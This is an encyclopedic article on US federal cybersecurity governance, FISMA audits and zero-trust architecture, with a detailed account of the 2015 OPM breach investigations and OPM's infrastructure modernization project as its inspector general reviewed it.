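# United States federal IT modernization and zero-trust mandates after the OPM breach

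## How US agencies are secured and what zero trust means

Federal IT modernization is the United States government's effort to replace or protect its agencies' aging computer systems. The effort became more urgent in 2015, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, disclosed that intruders had taken the personnel and background-investigation records of millions of people. Agencies use their old systems every day to pay staff, process benefits and hold records, so they could not shut them down and start again. Much of the work has therefore consisted of adding protection to systems while they keep running. Since 2021, the government has organized that work around zero trust, a design that checks every request for access and treats requests from inside an agency's network as no more trustworthy than those from outside.

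### Who sets the rules and who pays

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which President Obama signed on 18 December 2014, divides responsibility for the security of civilian agencies. Under section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets security policy and oversees compliance. The Department of Homeland Security administers that policy, largely through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The department can issue binding operational directives, which section 3552 of the same title defines as compulsory directions to an agency, and emergency directives against a particular threat. OMB may revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from its policies. National security systems and the most sensitive military and intelligence systems are governed separately.

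CISA can also install and run monitoring tools for agencies that ask, and since 2021 it has had the power to hunt for intruders on agency networks without asking first. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives agencies tools to monitor their own networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) that the program had generally met OMB's expectations for zero trust, but that CISA had not finished key work on detecting attacks on individual devices or keeping track of cloud systems.

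The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards. FISMA gives Homeland Security no authority over their content, and Homeland Security's directives may not conflict with them. The Secretary of Commerce can make a standard mandatory, but many NIST publications are only advice. NIST built 19 example systems with 24 outside collaborators for its practice guide to zero trust, which has no statutory authority.

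Two sets of auditors check the results. Section 3555 of the U.S. Code requires an independent evaluation of every agency each year. If the agency has an inspector general (an independent auditor within the agency), the inspector general's office (OIG) conducts the evaluation or hires a firm to do so. GAO also examines agencies periodically and reports to Congress.

Neither can force an agency to fix a problem. In *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the Secret Service, GAO recommended that the service finish moving its public-facing systems to a newer internet protocol. The service's parent department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026. GAO made 40 recommendations on zero trust to 17 agencies in November 2026. Four of those agencies neither agreed nor disagreed, according to Bracken's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026).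 Auditors also need agencies to hand over records. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) covers a GAO review of six agencies that had given system access to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not determine how far that access went or whether the agencies had followed security rules, and two agencies challenged its authority to investigate.

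FISMA requires each agency to describe the budget, staff and training its security program needs, but does not provide the money. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) set goals for agencies to meet by the end of fiscal year 2024 and told them to fund the first two years internally. If they could not, they could turn to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays agencies' upfront costs of replacing systems. OMB can set deadlines, but only Congress can appropriate money, and the agencies that run the systems have to start with the staff and funds they already have. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that when GAO asked that year why agencies had not fully followed the zero-trust guidance, officials gave limited staffing and funding among the reasons.

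### FISMA, authorization and the maturity scale

FISMA requires agencies to protect information in proportion to the harm that its theft, alteration or loss would do. The law applies even to very small bodies, such as the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, which Congress created after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The council has no servers, only laptops and a leased wireless connection, but it still underwent a full evaluation on 25 measures, reported in Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

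Three terms recur in these audits:

- **Authorization** is the formal decision, after a security assessment, that a system may operate. A system whose authorization has lapsed usually goes on working, but no responsible official has recently accepted its risks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let authorizations lapse, and its inspector general downgraded the bureau's whole security program partly for that reason, according to GRIP's *Fed OIG downgrades CFPB cybersecurity assessment to second-lowest level*.
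- **A legacy system** is an old system still in use that is costly to maintain, change or secure. Imagine a payroll program that looks up each user's rights in a fixed list which nobody has reviewed for years.
- **A high-value asset** is a system or data set whose loss would seriously harm the agency or the nation. OPM's background-investigation files are an example.

A system can be both old and highly valuable, and then it is hard to protect and dangerous to leave alone.

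Inspectors general grade each agency's security program on a five-level scale. The table paraphrases the definitions in the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which OMB developed with the inspectors general's council.

| Level | Name | Condition of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad Hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events as they arise |
| 2 | Defined | Written policies, but staff apply them inconsistently |
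| 3 | Consistently Implemented | Staff apply the policies consistently, but the agency lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and Measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and changes them accordingly |
| 5 | Optimized | Good practice is routine, and the agency regularly updates it as threats, technology and its mission change |

Level 4 normally counts as effective. Each year, the auditors score 20 core metrics and a smaller supplemental set (five in 2025), then average the scores. In Treasury OIG's example, two areas at level 3 and three at level 4 average (3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5, or 3.6. That figure is not rounded automatically, and an inspector general may call a program effective below level 4 if the result suits the agency's risks. The Gulf Coast council's auditors rated it effective in all six areas, although it averaged 3.82 on its core metrics and was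 at level 3 in three areas, including its ability to respond to and recover from an attack.

A single grade can hide a lot about a larger agency's security. HUD OIG put the Department of Housing and Urban Development at level 3 for fiscal 2025, with a score of 3.13 on the core metrics. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was also at level 3 on the core metrics, but at level 1 on the supplemental ones. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance* rated the department "Not Effective" for the sixth year running, and the department rejected three of the ten recommendations. The Environmental Protection Agency reached level 4 overall, with 19 of 25 metrics at that level, yet EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) still lists deficiencies. The Small Business Administration had the oddest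 results, as SBA OIG (2026) placed it at level 5 for incident response but below the effective baseline in the other nine domains.

The scale mostly grades how well an agency manages its security, which is related to but different from whether an intruder could get in. An agency with a good grade can still be breached through one badly configured server. OMB does instruct inspectors to consider actual incidents and the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. The 2025 edition added two metrics relevant to zero trust, one on data inventories and one on monitoring the condition of devices. OMB and the inspectors general's council planned to rework the metrics for 2026 and consider more zero-trust measures, but in March 2026 they told auditors to use the 2025 set again.

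### One login and one file request

Take a benefits analyst who works from home and needs one personnel file.

In a network guarded at its edge, an employee working remotely opens an encrypted tunnel to the agency, then types a password and a one-time code. The firewall lets her through, and her laptop then counts as inside the network. When she requests a file, the file server checks little beyond her account's standing permissions, which may cover thousands of other files. An intruder who tricked her into typing the password and code on a fake website could get the same access, then move from the file server to other machines.

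Security specialists call that second step lateral movement. It has been one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies, according to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference document on the subject, also known as SP 800-207. The document compares the guarded edge of a network to an airport checkpoint. Passengers are checked once, and then everyone in the boarding area is trusted equally. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

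In a zero-trust design, the analyst logs in to the personnel application itself, and joining the network does not give her access to it. She uses a smart card, whose credentials a fake website cannot capture and reuse. A gateway in front of the application, the *policy enforcement point*, holds her request while a second component, the *policy engine*, decides whether to allow it. The engine checks her identity and the state of her laptop, such as whether it has the latest security patches. It can also use the time, her location and her usual pattern of work. If the engine approves the request, it logs the decision, and a third component, the *policy administrator*, issues a credential for the session and instructs the gateway to open the connection.

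Her request for the file then requires a new decision, because permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. The engine may let her read the file but not delete it. If monitoring tools detect during the session that she is downloading hundreds of files, the engine can withdraw approval, and the gateway then cuts the connection.

Zero trust limits how far a break-in spreads but does not guarantee that none will occur. An intruder who has only an employee's password cannot get in. One who takes over her laptop after she has logged in can still reach whatever she can, at least until the monitoring detects it. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials and insiders among the remaining threats, and add a new one, an attacker who subverts the process that decides who gets access.

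Their formal definition describes zero trust as a collection of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners assume is already compromised. "Least privilege" means giving each user or program only the access that the task requires. Seven tenets fill this out:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
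2. The organization secures all communication, whether or not it stays on its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session.
4. Access depends on a policy that takes account of current facts about the user, the device and the circumstances.
5. The organization monitors the condition of every device it owns or admits, and trusts none by default.
6. It checks identity and permission before granting access and goes on checking during use.
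7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and improves its defenses with it.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organization may not fully reach, and they expect most to run a mixture of zero trust and edge defense while they modernize. An agency with legacy systems can hardly avoid this mixture. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) explains that such systems often rely on implicit trust, meaning that they seldom check a user's access and do so against fixed attributes. The payroll program with its fixed list cannot take in information about the state of a laptop, and changing it costs money.

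### CISA's pillars and stages

CISA's model divides the move to zero trust into five pillars: Identity, Devices, Networks, Applications and Workloads, and Data. Three capabilities span all five: Visibility and Analytics, Automation and Orchestration, and Governance. Agencies can advance in each pillar at a different pace until the pillars have to work together. For instance, a login check that depends on the state of a laptop requires the identity system and the device inventory to exchange data.

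Within each pillar, an agency progresses through four *stages*, which differ in how it applies least privilege, for example. At the Traditional stage, staff limit a user's rights once, when they set up the account. At Initial, the agency makes some adjustments later. At Advanced, rights change with assessments of risk and of the device's condition. At Optimal, automated systems across the whole organization grant users only the access they need, only when they need it.

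These stages are easy to confuse with FISMA levels, which are outside auditors' grades for an entire security program. Agencies use CISA's criteria to place themselves in the stages. CISA presents the model as one of many possible paths and warns that zero trust adoption may take years. HHS relies heavily on the model. Bracken reports that the department tracks its component agencies against it and has no central zero-trust plan.

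The current version of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model replaced the first, released in September 2021 (CISA, 2023), and the agency has continued to add guidance. *CISA Releases New Guide to Accelerate Federal Zero Trust Adoption* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a series of resources that CISA published to help agencies move away from perimeter-based network security.

### Outline of events, 2014 to November 2026

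- **18 December 2014:** President Obama signs FISMA.
- **2015:** OPM discloses the theft of its records.
- **18 December 2015:** Homeland Security gains the power to issue emergency directives to agencies.
- **August 2020:** NIST publishes SP 800-207.
- **1 January 2021:** Homeland Security gains the power to hunt for threats on agency networks without notice.
- **May 2021:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14028, which requires agencies to plan for zero trust.
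- **September 2021:** CISA releases the first version of its maturity model.
- **26 January 2022:** OMB issues the federal zero-trust strategy, memorandum M-22-09.
- **11 April 2023:** CISA releases version 2 of the model.
- **30 September 2024:** Fiscal year 2024 ends, and with it the time OMB allowed for the strategy's goals.
- **3 April 2025:** Inspectors general receive new metrics, two of them tied to zero trust.
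- **17 March 2026:** OMB and the inspectors general's council tell auditors to reuse the 2025 metrics.
- **July 2026:** CISA publishes its guide "The Journey to Zero Trust".
- **18 November 2026:** GAO reports that five of 22 civilian agencies had addressed all the federal guidance it checked on zero-trust implementation and planning.

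## The investigations of the OPM breach and the part played by old systems

Most of what the public knows about the OPM breach comes from Congress and the agency's auditors. In June 2015 a House committee questioned OPM's leaders, auditors and contractors at two hearings, and in September 2016 the committee's Republican staff published a 241-page report. OPM's inspector general had been examining the agency's security every year, so some of the criticism predates the discovery of the theft. These sources agree on most of the events but disagree about how far the age of OPM's computers explains the breach.

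### How the intruders got in and stayed

Attackers first gained access to OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned that something was wrong 20 months later, on 20 March 2014, when the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the Homeland Security unit that helps victims of attacks, warned the agency that data was leaving its network. The House report calls the intruder whom US-CERT had noticed Hacker X1, according to a chronology by the security news site Krebs on Security (2016).

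OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 to learn what the intruder wanted. They thought X1 was the only intruder, but on 7 May a second, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials that OPM had issued to an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that conducted background investigations. X2 then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to get back into the network.

X1 was meanwhile getting close to the background-investigation files. It had installed keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators, whose passwords would have opened the databases. OPM and Homeland Security therefore expelled X1 on 27 May, in an operation they named "the Big Bang". US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, later testified at the second hearing that the response team concluded on 28 May that it had removed the intruder (House Committee on Oversight and Government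 Reform, *OPM Data Breach*, 2017). The team had removed X1, but X2 was still in the network.

The intruders had also taken manuals and other material that amounted to a guide to OPM's systems and their most important users. OPM's leaders downplayed this theft. In July 2014 Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, said publicly that none of the personal information had been compromised. That month X2 began copying background-investigation files, and it continued through August. It copied the personnel records in December and began copying the fingerprints on 26 March 2015.

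OPM's staff found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the login with the KeyPoint credential. According to Barron-DiCamillo, they used one of the tools that US-CERT had recommended after the first intrusion. EINSTEIN, Homeland Security's system for monitoring agencies' internet traffic, had missed X2 because the versions then running at OPM could detect only previously described threats. After OPM described X2, Homeland Security searched past traffic for the same signs. The search led to a Department of the Interior data center that housed OPM's personnel records. OPM kept searching its own network and found evidence of another compromise. In early June, US-CERT's team established that this compromise had exposed the background files.

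CyTech, a small security vendor, also claimed a part in the discovery. It had found malware on OPM's systems on 21 April, and some newspapers credited it with uncovering the breach. Archuleta told the committee that the newspapers were wrong. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers rip OPM's 'failure'* (2015), CyTech itself said it could not tell whether OPM already knew. If the House report's date of 15 April is right, OPM discovered the breach six days before CyTech found the malware.

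According to the record of the first hearing, on 16 June 2015, Archuleta agreed with Representative Gerald Connolly that the break-in dated from late 2014 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *OPM*, 2016). That would have given the intruders four or five months, but they actually had more than eleven. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, cited an estimate by the security company FireEye that intruders went undetected for over 200 days on average, so X2's stay was long even for the time.

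KeyPoint's role was also in dispute. Archuleta told a Senate committee on 23 June that the attacker had used a compromised KeyPoint credential. The next day Eric Hess, KeyPoint's chief executive, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that there was no evidence that his company was responsible, and that the employee had been working on OPM's systems, not KeyPoint's. Both statements can be true, since neither covered where the intruder had obtained the credential. An intruder had also entered KeyPoint's own network. Homeland Security tested that network in 2014 at OPM's request and found no malware, but in September a different team found two computers infected with malware that commercial antivirus software could not detect. Hess said that neither US-CERT nor KeyPoint had found evidence that the malware had removed sensitive personal data.

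### What they took

The table combines the dates and totals in the House report with the descriptions that OPM's officials gave in June 2015.

| Records | People affected | When the intruders copied them | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | About 4.2 million | December 2014 | Social Security numbers, birth dates, job assignments, performance ratings, training |
| Background investigations | 21.5 million | July and August 2014 | Security-clearance questionnaires and the decisions on them |
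| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | From 26 March 2015 | Prints of people in the background-investigation files |

Together, these figures count many people more than once. Everyone in the fingerprint row is also in the row above it, and about 3.6 million people were in both the personnel and background files, so the breach affected about 22.1 million people in all.

The background files did the most harm. The questionnaire used for background checks, Standard Form 86, runs to 127 pages and asks about relatives, friends, foreign contacts and past conduct. Krebs on Security lists mental-health consultations, drug use and gambling debts among the subjects in the stolen reports. The files could also expose CIA officers who were not in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so a supposed State Department employee with no record at OPM might be a spy. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from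 the Beijing embassy after the breach, mainly for that reason. Investigators and security researchers widely attribute the theft to hackers working for the Chinese government, which denied responsibility.

Some of the damage came from how much data OPM kept on its network. Archuleta testified that its legacy systems dated back to 1985. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, asked why the network held the forms of people who were not currently being investigated. Moving those forms offline would have reduced the loss no matter how the intruders got in.

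### The dispute over COBOL

At the first hearing, Archuleta told Chaffetz that encryption was not feasible on networks that were too old. Representative Stephen Lynch later had to ask her several times before she confirmed that OPM had not encrypted the Social Security numbers. Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the agency had bought encryption tools and was applying them, but that some older systems might not be able to accept them. She described those systems as programs 25 to 30 years old, written in COBOL, a business programming language already in use in 1963.

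Patrick McFarland, OPM's inspector general, corrected this account in writing eight days later. His auditors knew that some of the systems involved in the breaches ran on modern operating systems and databases. OPM could have encrypted the data on those systems, or installed tools that detect and block large transfers of data. He also rejected the claim that OPM had to replace its whole infrastructure before it could deal with its immediate security problems. OPM was using that claim to justify a hurried rebuilding project that he thought it was managing badly.

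McFarland's correction disproves the general claim that the breached systems were too old to protect, but it does not show that age was irrelevant. He wrote of "some" systems and did not name them. Elsewhere in the same statement, he listed the programs that manage background investigations among those running on OPM's mainframes. He said these programs relied on legacy technology and would need complete renovation before OPM could move them. Age may therefore have limited what OPM could do to protect some of its most sensitive data.

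Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, testified that encryption would not have protected the data in this case, because the intruders had the credentials of legitimate users. A database decrypts records for its authorized users, and it would have done the same for an intruder logged in as one of them. Archuleta repeated his point at the second hearing. But if encryption would have made no difference, the inability of OPM's old systems to support it cannot have caused the loss.

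The age of the systems probably mattered more to what happened after the login. X2 reached the background files from one contractor's account, and later thefts extended to another department's data center. Zero trust is meant to limit such lateral movement, and Representative Tim Walberg asked about it at the first hearing. Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer at OMB, replied that zero trust was easier to apply to modern systems and very difficult or impossible to apply to some old ones. Scott had joined the government only months before and had no record at OPM to defend, so he is a better witness on this question than Archuleta or Seymour.

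### What OPM had left undone

Many of OPM's other weaknesses had little to do with the age of its software. OMB had told agencies to require smart cards for logging in to all their systems by the start of fiscal year 2012. At the end of fiscal year 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card to join the network, but none of its 47 major applications did, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014). Old software may explain why some applications could not read a smart card, but it hardly explains why none of them required one.

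Accounts of when OPM began requiring two-factor login for remote users appear to conflict. Krebs on Security quotes the House report's finding that this requirement, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have kept the intruder from continuing to use the network. Archuleta likewise said that OPM began introducing it that January. But auditors who did their fieldwork between April and September 2014 wrote that OPM's remote connection already required a smart card and a password, with security tokens for devices such as iPads that could not use the cards. Both descriptions could be accurate if some contractors or connections were exempt, but that is a guess.

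If two-factor login was introduced in January 2015 and worked, it is odd that the theft of fingerprint data began in late March. Either OPM had not finished introducing it, or X2 had a backdoor and did not need to log in again. A second factor would have been most useful on 7 May 2014, when X2 had a contractor's credentials but no backdoor yet.

The auditors also found that OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. Michael Esser, who directed the audits, said in his written testimony (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015) that OPM could not fully defend its network without one. He added that OPM owned good tools that it was not using fully. It scanned its servers for weaknesses every month, but some scans failed because the scanner lacked the right login, and some servers were never scanned. A second tool, which combined records from many machines to spot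 attacks, received data from only 80 percent of major systems, and those systems sent so much data that analysts had a backlog of false alarms.

Many servers in the auditors' sample lacked recent security patches. The owners of 38 of the 47 major systems were more than 120 days past their own deadlines for fixing known weaknesses. OPM had adequately tested the protections on 37 systems that year, and had not done so for all of them in over eight years.

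Esser attributed much of this to how OPM had organized the work. Each program office ran its own systems, and the people in charge of security often had no background in it and held another full-time job. The chief information officer was responsible for the agency's infrastructure but had little control over those offices. Replacing the mainframes would not have changed this arrangement, which was also a kind of legacy. OPM had started to fix it before the breach became public. In 2012 its director ordered the offices to hand over security to specialists, and by the end of fiscal 2014 four specialists were covering 17 systems. The auditors thought the plans good enough to downgrade their finding on security management from a "material weakness" to the less serious "significant deficiency".

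### Eleven systems without authorization

The most heated exchanges in June 2015 concerned systems that OPM was running without a valid authorization. Of the 21 systems due for a new authorization in fiscal 2014, 11 did not receive it on time. Those 11 made up nearly a quarter of the agency's 47 major systems. Five belonged to Seymour's office and two to the service responsible for background investigations. Two of the five were support systems, and more than 65 percent of the systems that OPM operated itself ran on one of them and were exposed to any weakness in it.

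The OPM Office of the Inspector General blamed poor planning for the 11 systems that lacked valid authorizations. Program offices started too late or did not budget for the contractors they needed, and they faced no consequences for missing the deadline. The auditors wanted OPM to judge system owners partly on whether their systems had valid authorizations. They also recommended that the director consider shutting down the systems that did not. OPM replied that its managers would work to keep authorizations current and avoid interruptions to its operations, and it shut down none of the 11 systems.

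Archuleta defended that decision before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. She said that turning off the systems would have left retirees unpaid and stopped the government from issuing new security clearances. Her argument was strong for the two support systems, because so many others depended on them. But the auditors had asked her to consider a shutdown, and she could have decided system by system. Turning off one of the 11, which tracked the inspector general's audit recommendations, would not have interrupted payments to retirees. That system held no personal information and belonged partly to the inspector general's office.

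Chaffetz accused Archuleta of leaving the records exposed after the inspector general had told her to shut the systems down. However, X2 had finished copying the background files, the largest loss, in August 2014, before the auditors published their recommendation on 12 November. Archuleta made a similar point when she said that the intruders were already inside by then. A shutdown that November might still have interfered with the later thefts of personnel records in December and fingerprints in March 2015, but the testimony does not establish whether those records were on any of the 11 systems.

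Seymour gave the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform a different defense. She described an authorization as "merely the documentation" of a system's protections and said the protections could be in place without it. In April 2015 she had signed a memorandum extending the old authorizations, and at the first hearing Archuleta said all of OPM's systems now had authorizations. McFarland disagreed. Under OMB's instructions, an extended authorization was not valid, and OPM had still not done the security assessments that the authorizations were supposed to be based on.

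Seymour was partly right. According to GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017), McFarland's auditors later wrote that a system without an authorization was not necessarily insecure, but was significantly more likely to have unidentified weaknesses. A valid authorization does not keep intruders out, either. KeyPoint had held one continuously, according to Hess. USIS, another company that conducted background investigations for OPM, had two. OPM visited the USIS site in May 2014 as part of a yearly review, and USIS discovered an attack on its systems the next month.

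The backlog grew after the breach, when OPM suspended authorization work against the auditors' advice while it rebuilt its infrastructure. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* reported up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization and still found no complete inventory. Edwards (2016), in *Inspector General*, reported that the next annual audit, in November 2016, put the number at 18.

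### The House report of 2016

Archuleta resigned in July 2015 and Seymour in February 2016. The Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published their report in September 2016, after investigating for about a year. They found that OPM could have prevented the breach, that its leaders had ignored repeated warnings from the inspector general, and that the intrusions of 2014 and 2015 were probably connected and possibly coordinated. The committee's online summary, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), adds that OPM misled the public about the damage and made false statements to Congress. The staff accused Seymour in particular of doing so, according to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016).

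The staff sided with McFarland on old technology, calling OPM's neglect of basic precautions "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*). They still recommended replacing legacy systems, which can be worth doing even if those systems were not the main reason for the breach. They also recommended giving chief information officers more power, using Social Security numbers less and improving the recruitment of security specialists.

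The evidence does not fully support the finding that OPM could have prevented the breach. In the passage that FedSmith quotes, the staff wrote only that basic controls and faster use of new tools could have delayed the theft, "potentially prevented" it or reduced its scale. They also conceded that they did not know exactly how and when the attackers first got in, largely because OPM had recorded too little of its network traffic, so nobody can say which precaution would have kept the first intruder out. The case against OPM is stronger for X2, because the investigators could identify the day X2 used a contractor's credential.

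The auditors had written the warnings in their annual audits beforehand, so hindsight did not shape what they wrote. But the 2014 audit alone contained 29 recommendations, and readers who know what happened next will naturally pick out the few that seem to fit. Esser opened his testimony at the first hearing by saying that, in his office's view, OPM's long history of poor management had ultimately led to the breaches. But when Cummings asked whether any of the specific weaknesses had done so, Esser said he could not answer because he did not know the details of how the breach had occurred.

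It is also hard to tell from OPM alone how dangerous its weaknesses were. Barron-DiCamillo, whose team had examined the network, testified that its condition in May 2014 was similar to that of comparable agencies. Many of them may have had the same gaps and escaped a comparable theft, perhaps because they held nothing as valuable as 21.5 million background files. An investigation of one breach can establish the order of events and rule out some explanations, such as the claim that all the stolen data was on computers too old to protect. Measuring how much a complete inventory or a smart-card requirement would have lowered the odds of a theft would require a comparison with agencies that the intruders tried and failed to steal from.

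The committee's Democrats rejected the report. Cummings objected that it paid too little attention to contractors, and that OPM had caught the intruders only because of advanced tools it had installed itself. He had made the first argument since the hearings, where he pressed for KeyPoint and USIS to testify and called KeyPoint the weak link. That argument deserves weight because X2 got in with a contractor's credential, although OPM decided what such a credential could access. OPM did find X2 itself, as his second argument holds, but only after X2 had copied the files.

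The committee's first recommendation was to reorient federal information security toward zero trust. In June 2015, when Walberg asked how far the government was from that goal, Scott told the same committee that a comprehensive shift would take "years and years" and that OMB was starting with the most valuable systems.

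## OPM's move to a new infrastructure, as its inspector general followed it

When Scott gave that answer, OPM was already trying to move off its old infrastructure. After US-CERT's warning in March 2014, the agency began adding security tools to its existing machines. During that work, it decided it would be better to build a completely new infrastructure and move all its systems there. OPM called this effort the Infrastructure Improvement Project and the new environment the Shell.

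McFarland and Norbert Vint, who later led the office as acting inspector general, examined the project in three reports between June 2015 and May 2016 and criticized it in each. OPM's written replies accompany two of the reports.

### The four phases

The table combines the description in McFarland's *Flash Audit Alert* (2015) with the progress that OPM and the auditors reported over the following year.

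| Phase | Work | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Add security tools to the existing network | OPM declared it complete by June 2015 |
| Shell | Build a new environment in two commercial data centers | Nearly complete in September 2015 and running by May 2016 |
| Migration | Rebuild OPM's applications and move them into the Shell | OPM was still listing and costing the systems in May 2016 |
| Clean-up | Wipe and retire the old equipment | Had to wait for Migration |

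The Shell was to have no mainframes and no legacy applications. OPM's technology officials told the auditors that they would move applications to the Shell only after rebuilding them to work with its security features. This rule would have kept old weaknesses out of the new environment, but it made Migration by far the hardest phase. The programs that paid retirees and reimbursed health insurers also ran on the mainframes and needed the same complete renovation as those for background investigations.

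The completed Tactical phase had put new tools around OPM's applications but left serious faults inside them. In the summer of 2015, OPM took e-QIP, the website where applicants fill in their background questionnaires, offline for several weeks because it had found fundamental security flaws in the site's design.

### An estimate that left out Migration

McFarland sent his alert to Archuleta on 17 June 2015, the day after the first House hearing. OPM had estimated that the Tactical and Shell phases would cost about $93 million. The President's budget request for fiscal 2016 included $21 million of this, Homeland Security contributed $5 million, and OPM was collecting the other $67 million from its own program offices through a special charge.

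The estimate did not cover the Migration phase. In June, McFarland wrote only that OPM had "many existing applications" to move. In September, he put the number at up to 400, including minor ones. When his auditors asked how OPM would pay, officials replied in essence that they would find the money somehow and that each program office would pay to move its own applications. Those offices' budgets were for OPM's core work, such as processing retirements.

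OPM expected the Migration phase to take 18 to 24 months, although it was still identifying the mainframe applications it had to move, and the assessment then under way covered only about 80 percent of its systems. McFarland compared the target with an earlier project, begun in fiscal 2009, to move a single financial system off the mainframe. That project was relatively well managed and had several independent overseers, but it took two years and cost over $30 million.

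The comparison probably overstates the cost of an average move, since many of the 400 applications must have been much smaller than an agency's financial system. OPM could also have moved several at once. Even so, OPM was allowing about as much time to move all 400 applications as one well-run move had taken.

McFarland also listed standard planning documents that OPM had not prepared, including a feasibility study, a test plan and a back-out plan, which sets out how to return to the old system if a move fails. A back-out plan is especially important for systems that have to keep running. If a rebuilt payment program broke down, OPM would need to be able to pay retirees with the old one.

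The inspector general agreed that a new environment was the right long-term goal and accepted that OPM had been right to rush the Tactical phase. But he feared that OPM would run out of money partway through Migration. It would then have to support several data centers indefinitely with resources that were already inadequate for one set of systems, and both the old and new environments might become less secure.

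### The business case and the contract

McFarland wanted OPM to prepare a Major IT Business Case, the document in which an agency justifies a large technology project to OMB and requests funding. Archuleta refused on 22 June, writing that a business case would take eight months to a year and stall urgent work. OPM had designed the Shell in September 2014, after that year's submission deadline, so waiting for the next round would have meant a year's delay. She described the moves as extensions of existing investments, which the owners of each system had already justified.

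OPM's argument that it lacked time to write a business case was good for the Tactical phase, when it had just found an intruder. The argument was weaker for the whole project, which would last years, because OPM could have written the business case while the Tactical work continued. Treating each move as part of an older investment would also have hidden the total cost from OMB and Congress.

Archuleta also rejected McFarland's recommendation to use commercial project-management standards, saying that OPM followed its own policy for developing systems. McFarland's office found in its audit for fiscal 2015 that OPM did not enforce that policy on all its projects, according to the summary that the blogger Dissent (2015) reproduced in *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain*.

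Funding soon became a problem. On 23 July, the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected OPM's request for another $37 million to speed up Migration (McFarland, 2015, *Interim Status Report on OPM's Responses to the Flash Audit Alert*). By 3 August, OPM had changed its mind about the business case and agreed to write one, which it submitted on 30 September. Vint's auditors later found that OPM had done almost none of the planning that such a document should summarize, so its compliance with the recommendation was mostly a formality.

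McFarland also objected to OPM's contract with Imperatis, the Virginia company that managed the project. OPM had hired it in June 2014 without inviting other bids. The award was part of an initial $20 million effort to strengthen OPM's defenses, according to a Nextgov story that the blogger Durusau excerpted. McFarland thought the emergency justified a no-bid award only for the Tactical phase, and he recommended open competition for Migration and Clean-up.

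Archuleta answered that the inspector general had misunderstood, and she told Congress that OPM had not yet awarded the contracts for the Migration and Clean-up phases. But the statement of work in Imperatis's contract covered all four phases. On 3 September Beth Cobert, who had replaced Archuleta as acting director, acknowledged that Imperatis would work on every phase. She added that it would provide only preparation and support for Migration and Clean-up, and that the contract did not cover rebuilding the applications, which was most of the work.

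Archuleta had therefore been right about the largest piece of Migration, but not about the contract as a whole. Cobert's correction did not settle the legal question. Federal rules limit an emergency contract to the time the emergency requires, up to one year. McFarland concluded that Imperatis should have done no work after the Tactical phase.

### The follow-up in May 2016

Vint's main finding, in *Second Interim Status Report* (2016), was that OPM had never carried out an analysis of alternatives. OMB requires agencies to compare the costs, benefits and risks of several options before they commit to a large project. OPM's staff said that Seymour had discussed possible alternatives with them, with input from Imperatis, which stood to gain from a large construction project. They could produce no record of these discussions.

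OPM had also said that OMB approved its project plan. When the auditors asked for the plan, they received what was essentially a list of security tools that OPM intended to buy.

By then OPM was spending about $25 million a year to maintain the Shell, nearly as much as it had once spent on moving the whole financial system. In the business case, it allocated only about 20 to 25 percent of the project's IT costs for fiscal years 2017 through 2020 to modernizing and moving applications, and the rest to securing and maintaining the old and new environments side by side. OPM officials told the auditors that their figures for Migration were "best guesses", and Vint thought the figures were much too low.

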